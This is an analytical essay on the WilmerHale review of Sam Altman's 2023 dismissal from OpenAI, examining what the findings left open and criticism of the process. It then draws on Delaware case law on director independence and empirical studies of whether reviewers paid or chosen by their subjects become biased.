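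OpenAI published the special committee's summary of the findings, so the public has the client's account of the lawyers' conclusions but not the lawyers' own text. According to that summary, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. The directors believed that removing him would ease management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company. They acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

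The committee then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Taylor and Summers held two of the board's three seats at the time. Taylor announced that the directors had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. Altman rejoined the board, and Desmond-Hellmann and two others became new directors.

By then Altman had been running the company again for more than three months. If the committee had reached the opposite conclusion, the board would have had to dismiss him a second time, with the same staff and investors watching. That doesn't prove that this prospect swayed the committee, but the board would have faced an easier choice if the inquiry had been held while he was suspended.

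### What the findings leave open

The review found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Very little that a chief executive does obliges a board to dismiss him, although a board may choose to do so for poor judgement or because the directors no longer believe him. The finding is therefore consistent with Altman having lied to the directors repeatedly or having been honest throughout.

In its public statement of 17 November, the old board said that Altman was not consistently candid. WilmerHale also concluded that this statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", so the lawyers agreed that this was the directors' real reason. The special committee did not publish whether the lawyers thought the directors were right, which is the question most people wanted the review to answer. Fortune reported on the day the findings were announced that OpenAI had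 not explained where the loss of trust came from or how it had led to a dismissal.

The summary gives more detail about what did not cause the dismissal. WilmerHale found that worries about "product safety or security" did not prompt the decision, and neither did the speed of OpenAI's work, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. This counts against a theory, which had circulated in the press since November 2023, that the directors panicked over a research breakthrough called Q*.

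WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not arise from product safety concerns fits less easily with what the former directors have said. One of Toner's complaints was that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes. If he had, a director might well describe her concern as about his honesty rather than any product. The finding could then be literally true, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal.

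The published findings do not mention Altman's investments. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy the same day, which suggests that someone thought the old one needed improvement.

### Complaints about the process

The New Yorker's article, published two years after the review ended, contains the most detailed criticism of how the review was run. Much of that criticism comes from unnamed people who took part in the inquiry or were close to it. They may have been protecting themselves or settling scores, and outsiders have no transcript to check their accounts against.

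They first complained that the lawyers concentrated on the events around the dismissal and took too little interest in whether Altman had been honest over the years. According to OpenAI's summary, the committee hired WilmerHale to review "the events concerning" the removal, but the firm also evaluated management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others that it identified itself. The original assignment was narrow if the real issue was years of alleged deception. Lawyers involved in the review told the magazine that it was independent and comprehensive, and Taylor also defended its thoroughness. Without seeing the committee's instructions to the firm, outsiders can't tell how far the lawyers pursued the wider issues.

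Some employees also felt that the investigators had done too little to protect their anonymity. They were being asked about Altman after he had already returned as their chief executive. The committee could normally waive the privilege over an interview, so employees could not be sure who would learn of anything damaging they said. OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline when it announced the results, after the interviews were over. However, the committee reported that many employees had cooperated, and the former directors, who had no jobs at OpenAI to lose, also spoke to the lawyers.

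The most prominent complaint was that WilmerHale never wrote a report. Its lawyers gave their findings to Taylor and Summers in oral briefings, according to The New Yorker. Many employees and executives had expected to read something much longer than a web page. Taylor said the briefings had made a formal written report unnecessary. That may be true for the committee's own purposes, since two people who have heard the evidence can vote without a document.

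Relying on an oral briefing is harder to defend for directors who joined the board later. Altman told the magazine he believed that the directors who arrived after his return had also received the briefing, but a person involved disputed this. If that person is right, those directors were supervising Altman without having heard the evidence about him from the lawyers who gathered it. A dated report with a list of recipients would have settled the disagreement.

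### The exchange in The Economist

The old and new directors argued publicly at length only once, in The Economist in spring 2024. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Toner and McCauley wrote that Altman had undermined the board's oversight and that senior people at the company had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying". They also complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify keeping him and had not released the investigators' report, which they evidently assumed existed.

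Taylor and Summers replied that they did not accept these claims. They wrote that their first step on joining the board had been to commission an outside review, and that both women had given it ample input. According to them, the reviewers had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. Taylor and Summers added that they had been in almost daily contact with the company for six months and had found him highly forthcoming.

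That last point is first-hand evidence, but it is about the wrong period, because Toner and McCauley were describing how Altman had treated the board before November 2023. A chief executive who has just lost his job for lack of candour has a strong reason to be forthcoming with the new directors reviewing his conduct.

Taylor and Summers also went a little further than the published finding. In its March summary, the committee reported WilmerHale's conclusion that safety concerns had not motivated the old directors. The summary did not address whether there were safety concerns serious enough to require a new chief executive.

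They pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair explanation of why Altman might not have thought the launch worth a call to the board, but it doesn't contradict Toner's claim that he never told the directors.

### What the Musk trial added

Most of the new evidence since then has come from Musk's lawsuit. In July 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal because they were relevant to the case, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). When the trial opened in spring 2026, the jury watched recorded testimony from Toner and McCauley.

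McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman: his resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also described repeated crises "stemming from Sam's behavior" and said other people at the company copied his dishonesty. Her testimony agrees with WilmerHale's finding that trust had broken down, and adds some of the explanation that the special committee left out. She gave it under oath, but she was defending her own decision.

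According to Courthouse News, Toner testified that OpenAI's original mission had been "deeply related" to safety and that safety lost priority as the for-profit side grew. This criticism of the company's direction does not show that any particular product worried the directors in November 2023.

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on how nonprofits should be run. They asked him to assume that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion applies only if the assumption is true, and Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000 by then. But the example shows that a dispute about safety can also be a dispute about honesty, a possibility the published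 findings do not address.

Nadella called the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and testified that he had never received a specific explanation beyond its public statement. He presumably meant an explanation from the directors themselves, because two days after the dismissal his colleague Scott emailed him and others a theory about why the board had really acted. Internal Tech Emails, a site that republishes court documents, has the email. WilmerHale also criticised the directors for giving important stakeholders no notice, and the evidence against the old board on this point is strong.

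The trial did not decide whether Altman had been honest with his directors. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Statutes of limitations set a deadline for bringing a claim, and a court must reject a late one even if every allegation in it is true. The case concerned OpenAI's obligations as a charity, so the jury was not judging the quality of WilmerHale's work either. The verdict therefore does not clear Altman a second time or prove that he escaped on a technicality.

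### Whether anyone has reopened the case

OpenAI does not appear to have commissioned a second review of Altman's conduct. Outside bodies have opened investigations of the company, but on other matters. In June 2026, days after OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general began examining user safety, data practices and the protection of children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

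Comer's House inquiry concerns Altman's conflicts of interest, but Comer did not ask for WilmerHale's interview notes or a record of what its lawyers told Taylor and Summers. Of the requests made in May, only the letter from state attorneys general to the SEC raised the reasons for Altman's dismissal.

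## Can a reviewer chosen in consultation with the executive be independent?

Under Delaware law, a reviewer chosen in consultation with the executive can be independent, but how easily this is established depends on who has to prove it. A shareholder who challenges a director's independence only because an interested person picked the director will lose. But a committee that asks a court to accept its findings about fellow directors must prove its own independence. A committee at the software company Oracle could not do so, even though its lawyers had interviewed seventy witnesses.

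Most of these rulings come from derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues in the company's name, often to recover money from its directors. The claim belongs to the company, so the shareholder must first ask the board to bring it, unless the directors are too compromised to consider the request fairly. Delaware judges therefore have long experience deciding whether directors can fairly judge a fellow director. These rulings apply to a governance review only by analogy, because no court has to approve one.

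### The nomination rule

In 1981 the board of Meyers Parking System gave an employment contract to Leo Fink, a 75-year-old director who owned 47% of the company's stock. Fink would earn $150,000 a year plus a share of the profits, followed by consulting fees for life, and his pay would not fall if he became unable to work. The board also lent him $225,000 without interest. Harry Lewis, a shareholder, sued without first asking the board to act. He argued that asking was pointless because Fink had personally selected every director.

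The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Aronson v. Lewis*. Moore (1984) wrote for the court that nomination by the people who control an election is "the usual way a person becomes a corporate director". If such a nomination disqualified people, companies with a dominant shareholder would have hardly any independent directors. Independence depends on whether a director decides on the merits, and Lewis needed specific facts to show that these directors were beholden to Fink. He had offered none, so the court sent the case back so he could amend his complaint.

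Moore conceded in a footnote that critics would accuse the court of ignoring the social pressures that stop directors from challenging one another. He thought judges could account for these pressures when a shareholder pointed to facts about a particular board.

Lewis did not claim that Fink had picked the directors to judge a complaint against him. An executive who helps fill board seats when an inquiry into his own conduct is already under discussion has a much stronger reason to prefer some candidates to others. Moore reasoned that somebody with power has to nominate directors, but that does not really answer this worry.

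Delaware's legislature wrote the nomination rule into statute in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Under the amended Delaware Code, an interested person's nomination of a director, or vote for him, "shall not, of itself, be evidence" that the director has a conflict. Because of the words "of itself," a judge can still weigh the nomination alongside other facts, much as Moore did.

The larger part of SB 21 created safe harbours. If informed, disinterested directors approve a deal in which an executive or controlling shareholder has a personal interest, shareholders generally cannot win damages or have a court undo it for breach of duty. Neff, Gerber and colleagues report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* that legislators passed the bill in response to controversial Court of Chancery decisions, and that opponents called it unconstitutional.

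The challenge came in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, where a stockholder objected to a deal covered by the new rules. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144's Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026) explains that the Court of Chancery passed two questions to the Supreme Court. The stockholder argued that the legislature had unlawfully stripped the Court of Chancery of its powers, and that the legislature could not apply the new rules to older deals.

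The justices unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. They held that SB 21 left the Court of Chancery's jurisdiction intact, even though it limited remedies. On the older deals, the defendants had argued that nobody has a vested right to a particular remedy (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments*, 2026). The old law still governs suits that were pending or complete by 17 February 2025, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law § 144* (2026), by Perla, Smith and colleagues at WilmerHale, the firm that reviewed Altman.

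### Listed and private companies

SB 21 also gave some directors a stronger presumption of independence, but only at companies listed on a national stock exchange. If the board has found that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that finding. OpenAI is not listed, so its directors do not get this presumption. The nomination rule, however, applies to private companies too.

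In June 2026 Vice Chancellor Lori Will issued the first interpretation of the presumption, in *Ayers v. Foley* (Gibson Dunn (2026) gives the date as 15 June). According to Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened*, she held that it applies not only to the safe harbours but also when a shareholder claims that asking the board to sue would be futile. Dechert, another law firm, lists the ties that were not enough to overcome the presumption when the shareholder merely alleged them: directors' pay, service on the same boards, business relationships, and minority stakes in the same professional sports teams.

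At a listed company, the board's finding that a director is independent now carries more weight in court. If OpenAI goes public, shareholders will learn more about its directors' dealings but will find it harder to persuade a judge that those dealings compromise a director's independence.

### When the committee has to prove it

A board that is too compromised to consider a lawsuit can appoint a special litigation committee to investigate the claims and decide whether the company should pursue them, settle or ask the court to end the case. The Delaware Supreme Court approved the practice in *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), but with a two-step test. The judge first examines whether the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The judge then makes an independent business judgement about whether the case should end, a step that nobody outside the company takes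 in a governance review.

Dallum (2009) notes that courts rarely reject such a committee, which makes the Oracle decision unusual. Shareholders had accused Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of selling shares in January 2001 while knowing that the company would miss its forecasts. Ellison's sales alone exceeded $894 million. Oracle gave the investigation to two Stanford professors, computer scientist Hector Garcia-Molina and law professor Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner.

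Both men had joined the board in October 2001, after the disputed sales. Two of the accused directors, Donald Lucas and Michael Boskin, had recruited them, with Lucas doing most of it. Before accepting, Grundfest asked Ellison and the finance chief, Jeffrey Henley, who was also accused, about a lawsuit based on the same facts.

Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, did not base his decision on any of this. He accepted that Grundfest had treated the answers as coming from men with an interest in clearing themselves, though he thought the committee's report should have mentioned the conversations. He contrasted Grundfest with a committee chairman at HealthSouth, who had announced in a press release, before the committee investigated, that the chief executive had not acted with guilty knowledge.

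The professors' links to Stanford were a bigger problem. Boskin was also a Stanford professor and had once taught Grundfest. Lucas had given the university $4.1 million of his own money and chaired a family foundation that had given it $11.7 million. Stanford's institute for economic policy, where Grundfest and Boskin were both senior fellows, had named its conference centre after Lucas. He had also donated $50,000 to the law school after Grundfest gave a speech at his request. In the months before the two professors joined Oracle's board, Ellison was publicly considering giving about $150 million for a new academic programme, and Stanford was one of the candidates.

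The committee's report disclosed Boskin's job, the members' knowledge that Lucas had made some donations, and the $50,000 gift. The shareholders' lawyers uncovered the rest by obtaining documents and testimony.

The committee answered that both professors had tenure and that none of the accused could hurt their careers. Strine agreed that nobody dominated them, but he rejected domination as the test. He asked whether any sensible person would let one of two brothers on a board investigate the other, even if both were wealthy, strong-willed and financially independent of each other. Friendship and loyalty to an institution can affect judgement as much as money can. Strine also thought it harder to accuse a colleague of serious wrongdoing than to refuse him a deal, and a committee of two has to make that accusation without the rest of the board.

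He did not assume that the professors had been lenient, and he found no bad faith. Grundfest might have been tougher on his old teacher, but either way he would have had the connection in mind when he should have considered only Oracle's interests.

The committee also argued that donations it had not known about could not have biased it. Strine doubted that the members had known so little, and he thought the argument hurt them, because a committee that has to prove its independence should have looked for such ties. The same objection applies to any company that calls its reviewers independent without knowing what ties they have.

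The committee's work was thorough. It met with its lawyers thirty-five times and wrote a 1,110-page report. The shareholders did not challenge its law firm, Simpson Thacher, whose only dealings with Oracle were a modest amount of legal work about six years earlier. The committee had also checked the firm's small bills to another company where Lucas was a director. Strine still refused to end the lawsuit because the committee members had troubling ties of their own, and hiring a respected law firm without such ties could not make up for that.

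Much of the difference between *Aronson* and *Oracle* comes from the stage each case had reached. Lewis had to supply facts that cast doubt on the directors, whereas Oracle's committee had to remove doubt about itself. *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, in the open casebook H2O, points out that ties that would not trouble a judge at the first stage can do so at the second. Even so, the rulings are not entirely consistent. Strine cites one case in which the court disqualified a university president who had secured $25 million from the company's chief executive, and another in which the court found no reason to doubt a university president after gifts of more than $1 million.

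### Friends and business partners

Thirteen years after *Oracle*, Strine, by then Delaware's chief justice, wrote the majority opinion in *Sandys v. Pincus*, a case about the games company Zynga and its founder, Mark Pincus. This time the shareholder bore the burden and still won. The directors whose independence the court doubted included two partners in the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. Investors who expect to do more deals together have a reason to stay on good terms, and Kleiner Perkins had "interlocking business relationships" with the people who had an interest in the case, according to Hunton & Williams' *Co-Owning an Airplane and Other Things That May Affect Director Independence* (2017).

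Zynga had not treated the two partners as independent either (Micheletti, Welch and Lynch, 2017, *Delaware Supreme Court Rules on Director Independence*). The presumption in SB 21 would therefore not have covered them, since it applies only to directors whom the board has already found independent. According to Business Law Today, six of the nine directors had conflicts, including Zynga's chief executive, whose livelihood Pincus controlled. One of the five justices dissented.

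Ordinary friendship usually matters less. Strine cited a ruling from 2000 in which a fifteen-year professional and personal relationship between a director and a chief executive did not by itself raise a reasonable doubt about the director's independence. In 2015 the Supreme Court distinguished a close friendship from a "thin social-circle friendship", but it gave little guidance on how to tell them apart, as Directors & Boards' *Director independence after Zynga* points out. Results vary because judges examine each decision separately. A director can be independent for one vote and not for the next, according to LexBlog's *Update on Director Independence* (2019).

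Courts have looked mostly at past favours and the fear of retaliation. Lin (2021) argues in *Beyond Beholden* that they overlook the hope of future rewards, such as further appointments from a controlling shareholder. Her evidence concerns controlling shareholders, and Altman is not one. But a chief executive who invests in many startups can also offer board seats and introductions, and a reviewer may hope for these without already owing him anything.

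A committee may not count as independent if even one member is compromised. In a case about the dating company Match Group, the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that shareholders had raised a valid doubt about one committee member's independence but still treated the committee as an independent negotiator. The state's Supreme Court reversed the finding about the committee. SB 21 has since relaxed the rule for most deals with controlling shareholders. The committee now needs at least two members whom the board has found disinterested, and a majority of the members who are in fact disinterested must approve the deal. H2O describes part of the new scheme as a "watered-down version" of the earlier requirements.

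### Ellison's second case

Ellison later faced another lawsuit with a different outcome. In 2016 Oracle bought NetSuite, a software company he had co-founded and partly owned, and shareholders alleged that he had forced Oracle to overpay. Oracle set up a special litigation committee, which investigated the claims, failed to reach a settlement and then let the shareholders continue the suit. Delaware Litigation's *Garner Exception to Attorney Client Privilege* calls this rare. The case shows that a committee inside a company with a dominant founder can decline to protect him.

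The shareholders still lost at trial. After ten days, the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded that a different committee had negotiated the purchase free of Ellison's influence. He had removed himself from the process, and the committee had full power over the deal, according to CaseBriefsCo's *In Re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*. The judge also praised the committee for using independent advisers, as a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2023) explains, and held that Ellison's potential to influence the board did not by itself make him its controller. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling on 21 January 2025, Sidley reported.

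In 2003 the committee lost because of its members' ties to the accused, and in the NetSuite case the defendants won largely because of what Ellison and the committee did once the conflict was clear. Ellison's prominence at Oracle did not decide either case.

### How much say is too much

"Chosen in consultation with the executive" can describe very different arrangements. The table below sets them out in order of increasing involvement.

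| The executive's part | What happens | What the board can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The board names the reviewer and then tells him | Choose anyone |
| Consulted | The board asks for his comments first | Choose anyone, knowing what he thinks |
| Given a veto | He can reject candidates | Choose someone he will tolerate |
| Proposing names | He suggests candidates | Accept them or look elsewhere |
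| Choosing | He picks the reviewer | Accept his choice |

A board can hardly avoid informing the executive, since the reviewer will want to interview him. Consulting him can also improve the choice, because he may know that a law firm once represented a competitor or that a proposed committee member has a grudge against him. Strine points out that ties can bias a reviewer in either direction, so the executive can fairly raise such objections. The board should then check them itself.

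An unlimited veto gives an executive nearly the same power as choosing the reviewer. Suppose a board has six suitable law firms in mind. If the executive may reject only one, the board can still choose among the other five. If he may reject as many as he likes, he can eliminate all but his favourite without proposing any firm himself.

Whether proposing names is worse than holding a veto depends on what the board does with the names. The board keeps control of the decision if it adds its own candidates and checks everyone's ties, but if it simply accepts the executive's list, the executive has chosen the reviewer. Lucas and Boskin found the professors for Oracle, and the company could have limited the damage by asking a few questions about Stanford before it formed the committee.

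Under *Aronson*, even the arrangement in the last row of the table is acceptable for ordinary board seats. That standard is too lenient for a reviewer of the executive's own conduct, because people would have little reason to trust a finding in his favour. The executive can also have more influence over the choice than his formal role suggests. If a chief executive has just shown that most of the staff will leave with him, even his mild preference may work as a veto.

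### When consultation is tolerable

None of these rulings sets a test for an executive who has a say in choosing his own reviewer, but together with the amended statute they suggest some conditions.

Someone other than the executive must make the decision and have the power to decide against him. For deals with a controlling shareholder, the Delaware Code protects a committee's approval only if the committee had authority to reject the deal. Oracle's 2003 committee could decide what to do about the lawsuits without the approval of the rest of the board. A committee that can only make recommendations still depends on the votes of directors who may be closer to the executive.

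The board should also disclose the reviewer's ties and the consultation itself. Under the safe harbour for executives' own deals, the directors who vote must know about the executive's interest in the deal and any part he played in starting or negotiating it. Similarly, in a governance review, directors need a record of whom the executive suggested, whom he opposed and what he discussed with the candidates before they vote. Staff and investors need at least a summary of that record, because they cannot demand documents as Oracle's shareholders did.

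The reviewer should choose its own lawyers, as Markel and Fedner's guide recommends. Besides its law firm's work for Oracle, Oracle's committee checked the firm's bills to a company where one of the accused sat on the board. For Altman, the same check would have to include startups he partly owns and OpenAI's large investors.

Finally, the executive must not be able to end the review, change its scope or remove the people running it. *Director Independence and the "Threat of Removal"*, a post on the blog The Race to the Bottom about a 2014 case involving the drug company Cornerstone Therapeutics, argues that a formally independent director may not be independent in practice. A chief executive usually cannot vote a director out, as a controlling shareholder often can, but may have enough support among staff and investors to force a director to resign.

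If all these conditions hold, a board can safely consult the executive and even consider names he suggests. An unlimited veto fails the first condition because it gives him control over the choice of reviewer, regardless of who formally makes it.

### OpenAI's choice of reviewers

Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo for the new board, which puts him in the fourth row of the table, though the proposal needed the departing directors' approval. No public evidence puts him past the first row for the choice of WilmerHale.

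The best argument that the committee was independent is that the departing directors agreed to its members. They had insisted on an inquiry, so they had good reason to refuse anyone they thought would suppress it. D'Angelo, who stayed on the board, knew the evidence behind the dismissal and could tell if an account left it out. WilmerHale was an established firm with a reputation to lose.

The published findings also credit the old board with describing its reasons accurately, which a committee determined to please Altman could have left out.

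These arguments have limits. The old directors consented when nearly all the staff were threatening to resign, so their consent may only show that Taylor and Summers were the best candidates they could get. It is unclear whether D'Angelo heard the lawyers' briefings, and his vote to dismiss Altman gave him a stake in the result. Hiring WilmerHale doesn't guarantee independence either. In the Oracle case, nobody objected to the committee's law firm, Simpson Thacher, but the committee still failed to show that it was independent.

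The first argument against independence is timing. Oracle's professors joined the board several months before it asked them to investigate. But Taylor and Summers joined OpenAI's board under an agreement that already included an inquiry into Altman, after what The New Yorker called close conversations with him. The nomination rule therefore does little to support OpenAI's case.

Taylor and Summers also knew that three of the four directors who dismissed Altman had lost their seats within days. Altman had no formal power to remove the new directors, but they had just seen staff and investors in effect remove directors for him.

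There is less public evidence of personal ties between Altman and the new directors than of ties at Stanford. Conversations before an appointment are normal, and Altman's texts do not show what he and Summers discussed. Sierra, the company Taylor runs, is now an OpenAI partner, which would matter more if the two companies were already dealing with each other during the review. D'Angelo and Altman have both held stakes in the chip maker Cerebras. Shared minority investments did not disqualify anyone in *Ayers*, and D'Angelo's did not stop him from voting to dismiss Altman.

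OpenAI met some of the conditions for tolerable consultation. Altman was off the board when it received the findings and voted on his future, and according to OpenAI, the committee hired its own lawyers. There is no evidence that he changed the scope or tried to stop the inquiry, though outsiders cannot rule this out without seeing the committee's instructions to WilmerHale. OpenAI did badly on disclosure, because the texts showing Altman proposing directors became public through Musk's lawsuit, long after the review ended.

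Altman's part in selecting the committee did not make an independent review impossible, and it would not be enough if critics had to prove that the committee was biased. But the committee should have to prove its independence, as Oracle's did, because OpenAI asks staff, investors and regulators to rely on the review and holds nearly all the relevant documents. The public record does not provide that proof.

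A court would probably never have examined the question, because the board belonged to a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shareholders to bring a derivative suit, so nobody could subject the board's committee to the scrutiny that Oracle's committee received.

Several missing facts would help to settle whether WilmerHale was independent. It is not known who suggested the firm, and OpenAI has not said what the firm's conflict check covered. An earlier relationship with Microsoft or Thrive Capital, for example, would deserve an explanation, since both wanted Altman back. It is also not known whether Altman saw or commented on the findings before the committee announced them.

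What Altman, Taylor and Summers said to each other matters most. Since Altman reportedly wanted the board to clear him, he may well have told both men that he had done nothing wrong, and they may have asked him about it before agreeing to serve. Grundfest did much the same at Oracle, and Strine did not fault him for it. It would be more serious if, before the lawyers had interviewed anyone, either man had told Altman how the inquiry was likely to end.

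## Does being chosen or paid by the subject change what reviewers find?

Judges rely largely on experience to decide whether a tie could bias a reviewer. Economists and psychologists have measured what happens when an examiner works for someone with a stake in the result. In several quite different settings, the examiners' findings shifted in the client's favour, though the size of the shift varies a lot and not everyone agrees that it amounts to bias. The most striking results come from factories in India.

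### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly environmental audit with the state regulator. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change that arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants in two industrial regions.

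The old system already had safeguards: an auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who cheated. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

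The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each treated plant and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

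Late in the second year, the colleges made the same checks at a sample of untreated plants, which showed how the ordinary system performed. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the checks found that 59% of the plants were above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to satisfy the regulator without looking too good. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

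The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors working under it still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had placed it than at plants that had hired it. This suggests that finding an honest reviewer is not enough, because these firms' honesty depended on who had hired them and who was checking.

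Treated plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). A few extremely dirty plants in the untreated group account for part of that difference, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. More accurate reports presumably reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

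The experiment can't show whether the random assignment or the central pool caused the results, because every treated plant got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately.

The parts also depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency win business even when somebody checks the readings. If nobody checks, a well-paid auditor can take the fee and keep inventing numbers. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

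Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began. The timing suggests that the bonus contributed to the jump, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else could have changed at the same time.

### When bond issuers started paying

In the Gujarat study, inspectors could go back and measure the pollution. Studies of professional judgement, such as those of credit ratings, rarely have such a clear right answer, so their results are much harder to interpret.

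A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Until July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, as its competitor Moody's had done since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

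Before the switch, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's, but afterwards the difference disappeared. Because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, enough to save an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. They rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

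Jiang and colleagues conclude that the conflict of interest inflated the ratings, but higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults once issuers paid them, and reinterpreted the higher ratings as more informative. S&P may have been too harsh before, or the new fees may have paid for better work.

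Both readings could be partly right, since an agency could improve its analysis and still favour its best customers. But the dispute weakens the ratings study as evidence of bias. The study shows that S&P's opinions changed when the payer changed, but not whether they became less accurate. Companies could similarly argue that a law firm reviewing their governance may learn things an outsider would miss if the board pays it well and the company cooperates.

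### Bias that the reviewer believes

A lawyer who decides that an executive's misleading email was "a misunderstanding" may be completely sincere, unlike an auditor who invents a pollution reading knowing that it is false. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three psychology experiments on this kind of sincere error.

In one experiment, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those told they were hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for the investor. No real client existed, and nobody's income depended on the answer. The auditors were also unusually wary because they had recently come from Arthur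 Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and because the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

In another experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an adviser to each. Eight finance and accounting professors had valued the company at $14 million. After advising their clients, the advisers gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and they could earn a cash bonus for getting close to the professors' figure. Even with this incentive, they couldn't set aside their clients' views. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

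The advisers also misjudged how much their role had affected their valuations. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

The experimenters also varied the advisers' pay. Some got a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some a chance of future business from the client. These differences did not significantly change the private valuations. In a third experiment, everyone got a fixed fee, and the same split between the two sides appeared whether or not the advisers had met their clients.

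This could mean that a flat fee does nothing to protect a reviewer's judgement, but with only about nineteen advisers in each pay scheme, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

The advisers were also openly on one side before anyone asked them to be neutral, whereas a reviewer is told to be neutral from the start. The experiments therefore apply best to a law firm that has already defended the company, or to a director who has publicly defended the chief executive. They are weaker evidence about a firm with no previous ties to the company or the chief executive.

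### Committees that went after their colleagues

If these pressures always decided the outcome, a committee of directors would never act against other directors. Lawyers long believed this was more or less true of special litigation committees. An earlier survey of published court rulings up to 1988 found forty-four committee decisions, only one of which favoured pursuing the claims.

In *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees* (2009), Myers suspected that court rulings were a poor sample of the committees' decisions, because usually nobody objects when a committee settles a case, so a judge has little reason to write an opinion. He searched companies' SEC filings instead and identified the decisions of 97 committees between 1993 and 2006. Committees sought to dismiss every claim in 60% of cases, settled at least one claim in 30% and pursued at least one in 10%. His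 suspicion seems right, since settlements made up only 7% of the decisions in published rulings.

The settlements also recovered more than token amounts. The median recovery was 0.25% of the company's value when a committee settled, 0.75% when it pursued claims, and zero when it wanted the case dismissed. Myers suggests that committees may be distinguishing strong claims from weak ones.

This is the best evidence against the cynical view that directors never find against each other, but it has limits. The study counts a committee as having settled even if it settled one minor claim and dropped everything else. Companies that chose to disclose these matters may have had more conscientious directors. The filings did not reliably identify committee members, so the study can't show whether members closer to the defendants were more lenient.

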